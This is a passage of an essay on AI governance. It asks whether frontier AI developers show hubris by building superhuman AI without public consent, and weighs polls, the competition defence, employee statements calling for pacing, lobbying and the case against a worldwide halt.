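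People can expect superhuman AI without agreeing to it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans thought somebody would build it eventually, but nearly three-quarters wanted development to be slow and heavily regulated.

These polls can't authorize or forbid anything, because a thousand people answering the telephone can't bind everyone else. Many of them may never have thought about superintelligence, and all of them were Americans. But the polls are evidence against any developer who claims that the public has tacitly agreed. Nor can he easily claim that the public trusts him to decide, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

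### Benefits and competitors

Developers also point to the diseases that AI might cure. But if a bank clerk invests your savings without asking and doubles them, he still had no right to do it, even though you are richer. The prospect of a large gain was a good reason to ask you, because you might well have agreed. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably want the operation, but the public can answer for itself, and much of it is asking developers to slow down.

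The competition defence is that if one developer stops, a less careful one will build the same thing anyway, so stopping makes nobody safer.

The plea of competition, if true, bears mainly on the first premise, because a developer who only does what a rival would have done adds little to the danger. It can also give him a little authority. A bus passenger who grabs the wheel from a drunk driver has no mandate from the other passengers, but nobody would call him arrogant for steering to the side of the road. He would be arrogant if he then drove everyone to a town of his own choosing, or kept the wheel when a sober driver turned up. A developer who pleads competition has to show that his rivals are worse and that he is using his position only to make everyone safer.

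The plea that one's own company would be the most careful is suspicious because nearly all of the companies make it, and at most one of them can be right. In Häggström's summary of the history, OpenAI's founders partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. A founder who thinks he may decide for everyone because he trusts only himself also comes close to hubris in the everyday sense, since his authority depends on his good opinion of himself. Häggström accepts that such motives explain the race but says they don't automatically excuse it.

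The competition defence can also become a claim that nobody is deciding anything. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, criticises this kind of talk in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* He argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and so leave the choice to a small group of technologists. O'Sullivan also thinks the prediction is a strategy for gaining power. He may be wrong about the motive but right about the effect, since people who sincerely believe AGI is inevitable can talk others out of a decision just as well as people who say so cynically.

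### Asking for rules while building

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a certain capability.

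Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both their companies endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most employees didn't sign. The signatories made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, according to a count reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

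In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. The usual solution is an enforceable agreement, so the signatories were asking for the right sort of thing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI went further when he signed, and more or less accepted the third premise. He agreed strongly that democratic processes rather than individual labs should decide the pace of progress, and added that this is impossible if the public lacks the information.

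Nate Soares thought the statement was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, it would be closed immediately. He is probably right about the bridge, but officials are responsible for closing unsafe bridges, and nobody has the equivalent job for AI.

By asking for rules, a developer can do a good deal to rebut the charge of vice, but very little to rebut the charge of imposing a risk now without authorization. The developer is like a man on a street where everyone burns rubbish in the garden on windy nights, who asks the council for a ban but goes on burning. His request suggests that he doesn't think the decision should be his and would accept a rule that bound him, but sparks from his fire are still landing on the roof next door. Vance, who was answering a proposal that included coordination with China, would tell him to put out his own fire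 first.

A request for regulation also has to be sincere. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, from 2023, reports that OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules while saying it wanted regulation. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute noticed that the company always asked for rules on AGI, or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Secrecy is another bad sign, because lawmakers can't regulate what they aren't told about. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic complained in a 2024 letter, quoted by The Hill, that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns".

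In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian's explanation, quoted in Common Dreams, is that stopping "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands". A developer could show that this explanation doesn't apply to him by publicly promising to stop as soon as named rivals do, and by letting inspectors check. If competition is really what keeps him building, he would give up almost nothing by promising this.

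### Whether this is *hybris*

The developers probably don't commit *hybris* in Aristotle's sense, since nothing suggests that they expose strangers to risk for the pleasure of humiliating them. Cairns's broader account fits some of them better, because it says a person can commit *hybris* merely by overrating his own claims and so overlooking other people's. The founder who trusts nobody but himself is a good candidate. The account fits Wolfe poorly because he hasn't overlooked the public's claim to decide, although he works for a company that keeps building before the public has decided.

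### The same charge against a worldwide halt

People who want to halt AI everywhere would also be deciding for everyone. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would eventually prevent one death in a hundred, each year of delay would lead to about 600,000 more deaths, among people who haven't agreed to the delay. A worldwide halt would also need someone to watch for violations and punish them. Daniel Faggella, whom thezvi quotes, calls "international tyranny and lock-in" one terrible extreme and releasing uncontrollable AGI the other.

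Some people will have to live with a decision they rejected, even if everyone has a veto. One person could still decide for everybody, either by vetoing the building of powerful AI or by vetoing a halt to it.

The two decisions still differ, because a government that halts AI can usually restart it, while a developer who loses control of a superintelligence may have no second chance. This is a reason to make waiting the default while people work out how to decide, but a halt can continue after the reasons for it are gone. One OpenAI employee who signed the July statement promised to fight to make sure that "we don't pause forever". The Statement on Superintelligence at least gives conditions for lifting the ban. An indefinite halt to all AI would be harder to justify, since CBS found that very few Americans wanted one.

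Campaigners who collect signatures for a ban want an institution to make the decision. An opponent of AI who burns down a data centre has made it himself, with much the same confidence in his own judgement as the founder he hates. A government would be doing the same if it attacked another country's data centres to enforce a halt that country had never accepted. A treaty would be better, though even one between the United States and China, which thezvi's post mentions as a possible start, would involve countries with only about a fifth of the world's people.

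A legislature may well make a worse decision than a company would. Its members usually know less about AI and may be slow, and companies lobby them. But people who dislike the decision can read the debate, challenge the law in court and vote against the legislators who passed it. Most legislators also wouldn't become billionaires by approving the technology. Athens audited its magistrates for similar reasons. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, sometimes only barely, and a member of the public like Ron Theusch in Minnesota can't vote him out. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days.

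### Bad people or missing laws

Even the most scrupulous person, if she took over a frontier developer, would make decisions that affect everyone, because no institution has the job of making them. She could close the company, but she might doubt that this helped if her rivals carried on. So some of what looks like a chief executive's vice is a gap in the law, for which legislators are partly to blame.

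A humble AI developer would publish what she knew about the dangers, put off any step she couldn't reverse, and support rules that cost her money. An arrogant one would welcome the lack of rules and try to preserve it. Lobbying to weaken a law is therefore better evidence of hubris than building a powerful model, since it shows that someone wants to go on deciding for everyone. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe counts against its leaders on this test. Amodei's proposal to let government block risky models counts in his favour, and will count for more if he supports a bill that would block one of his own.
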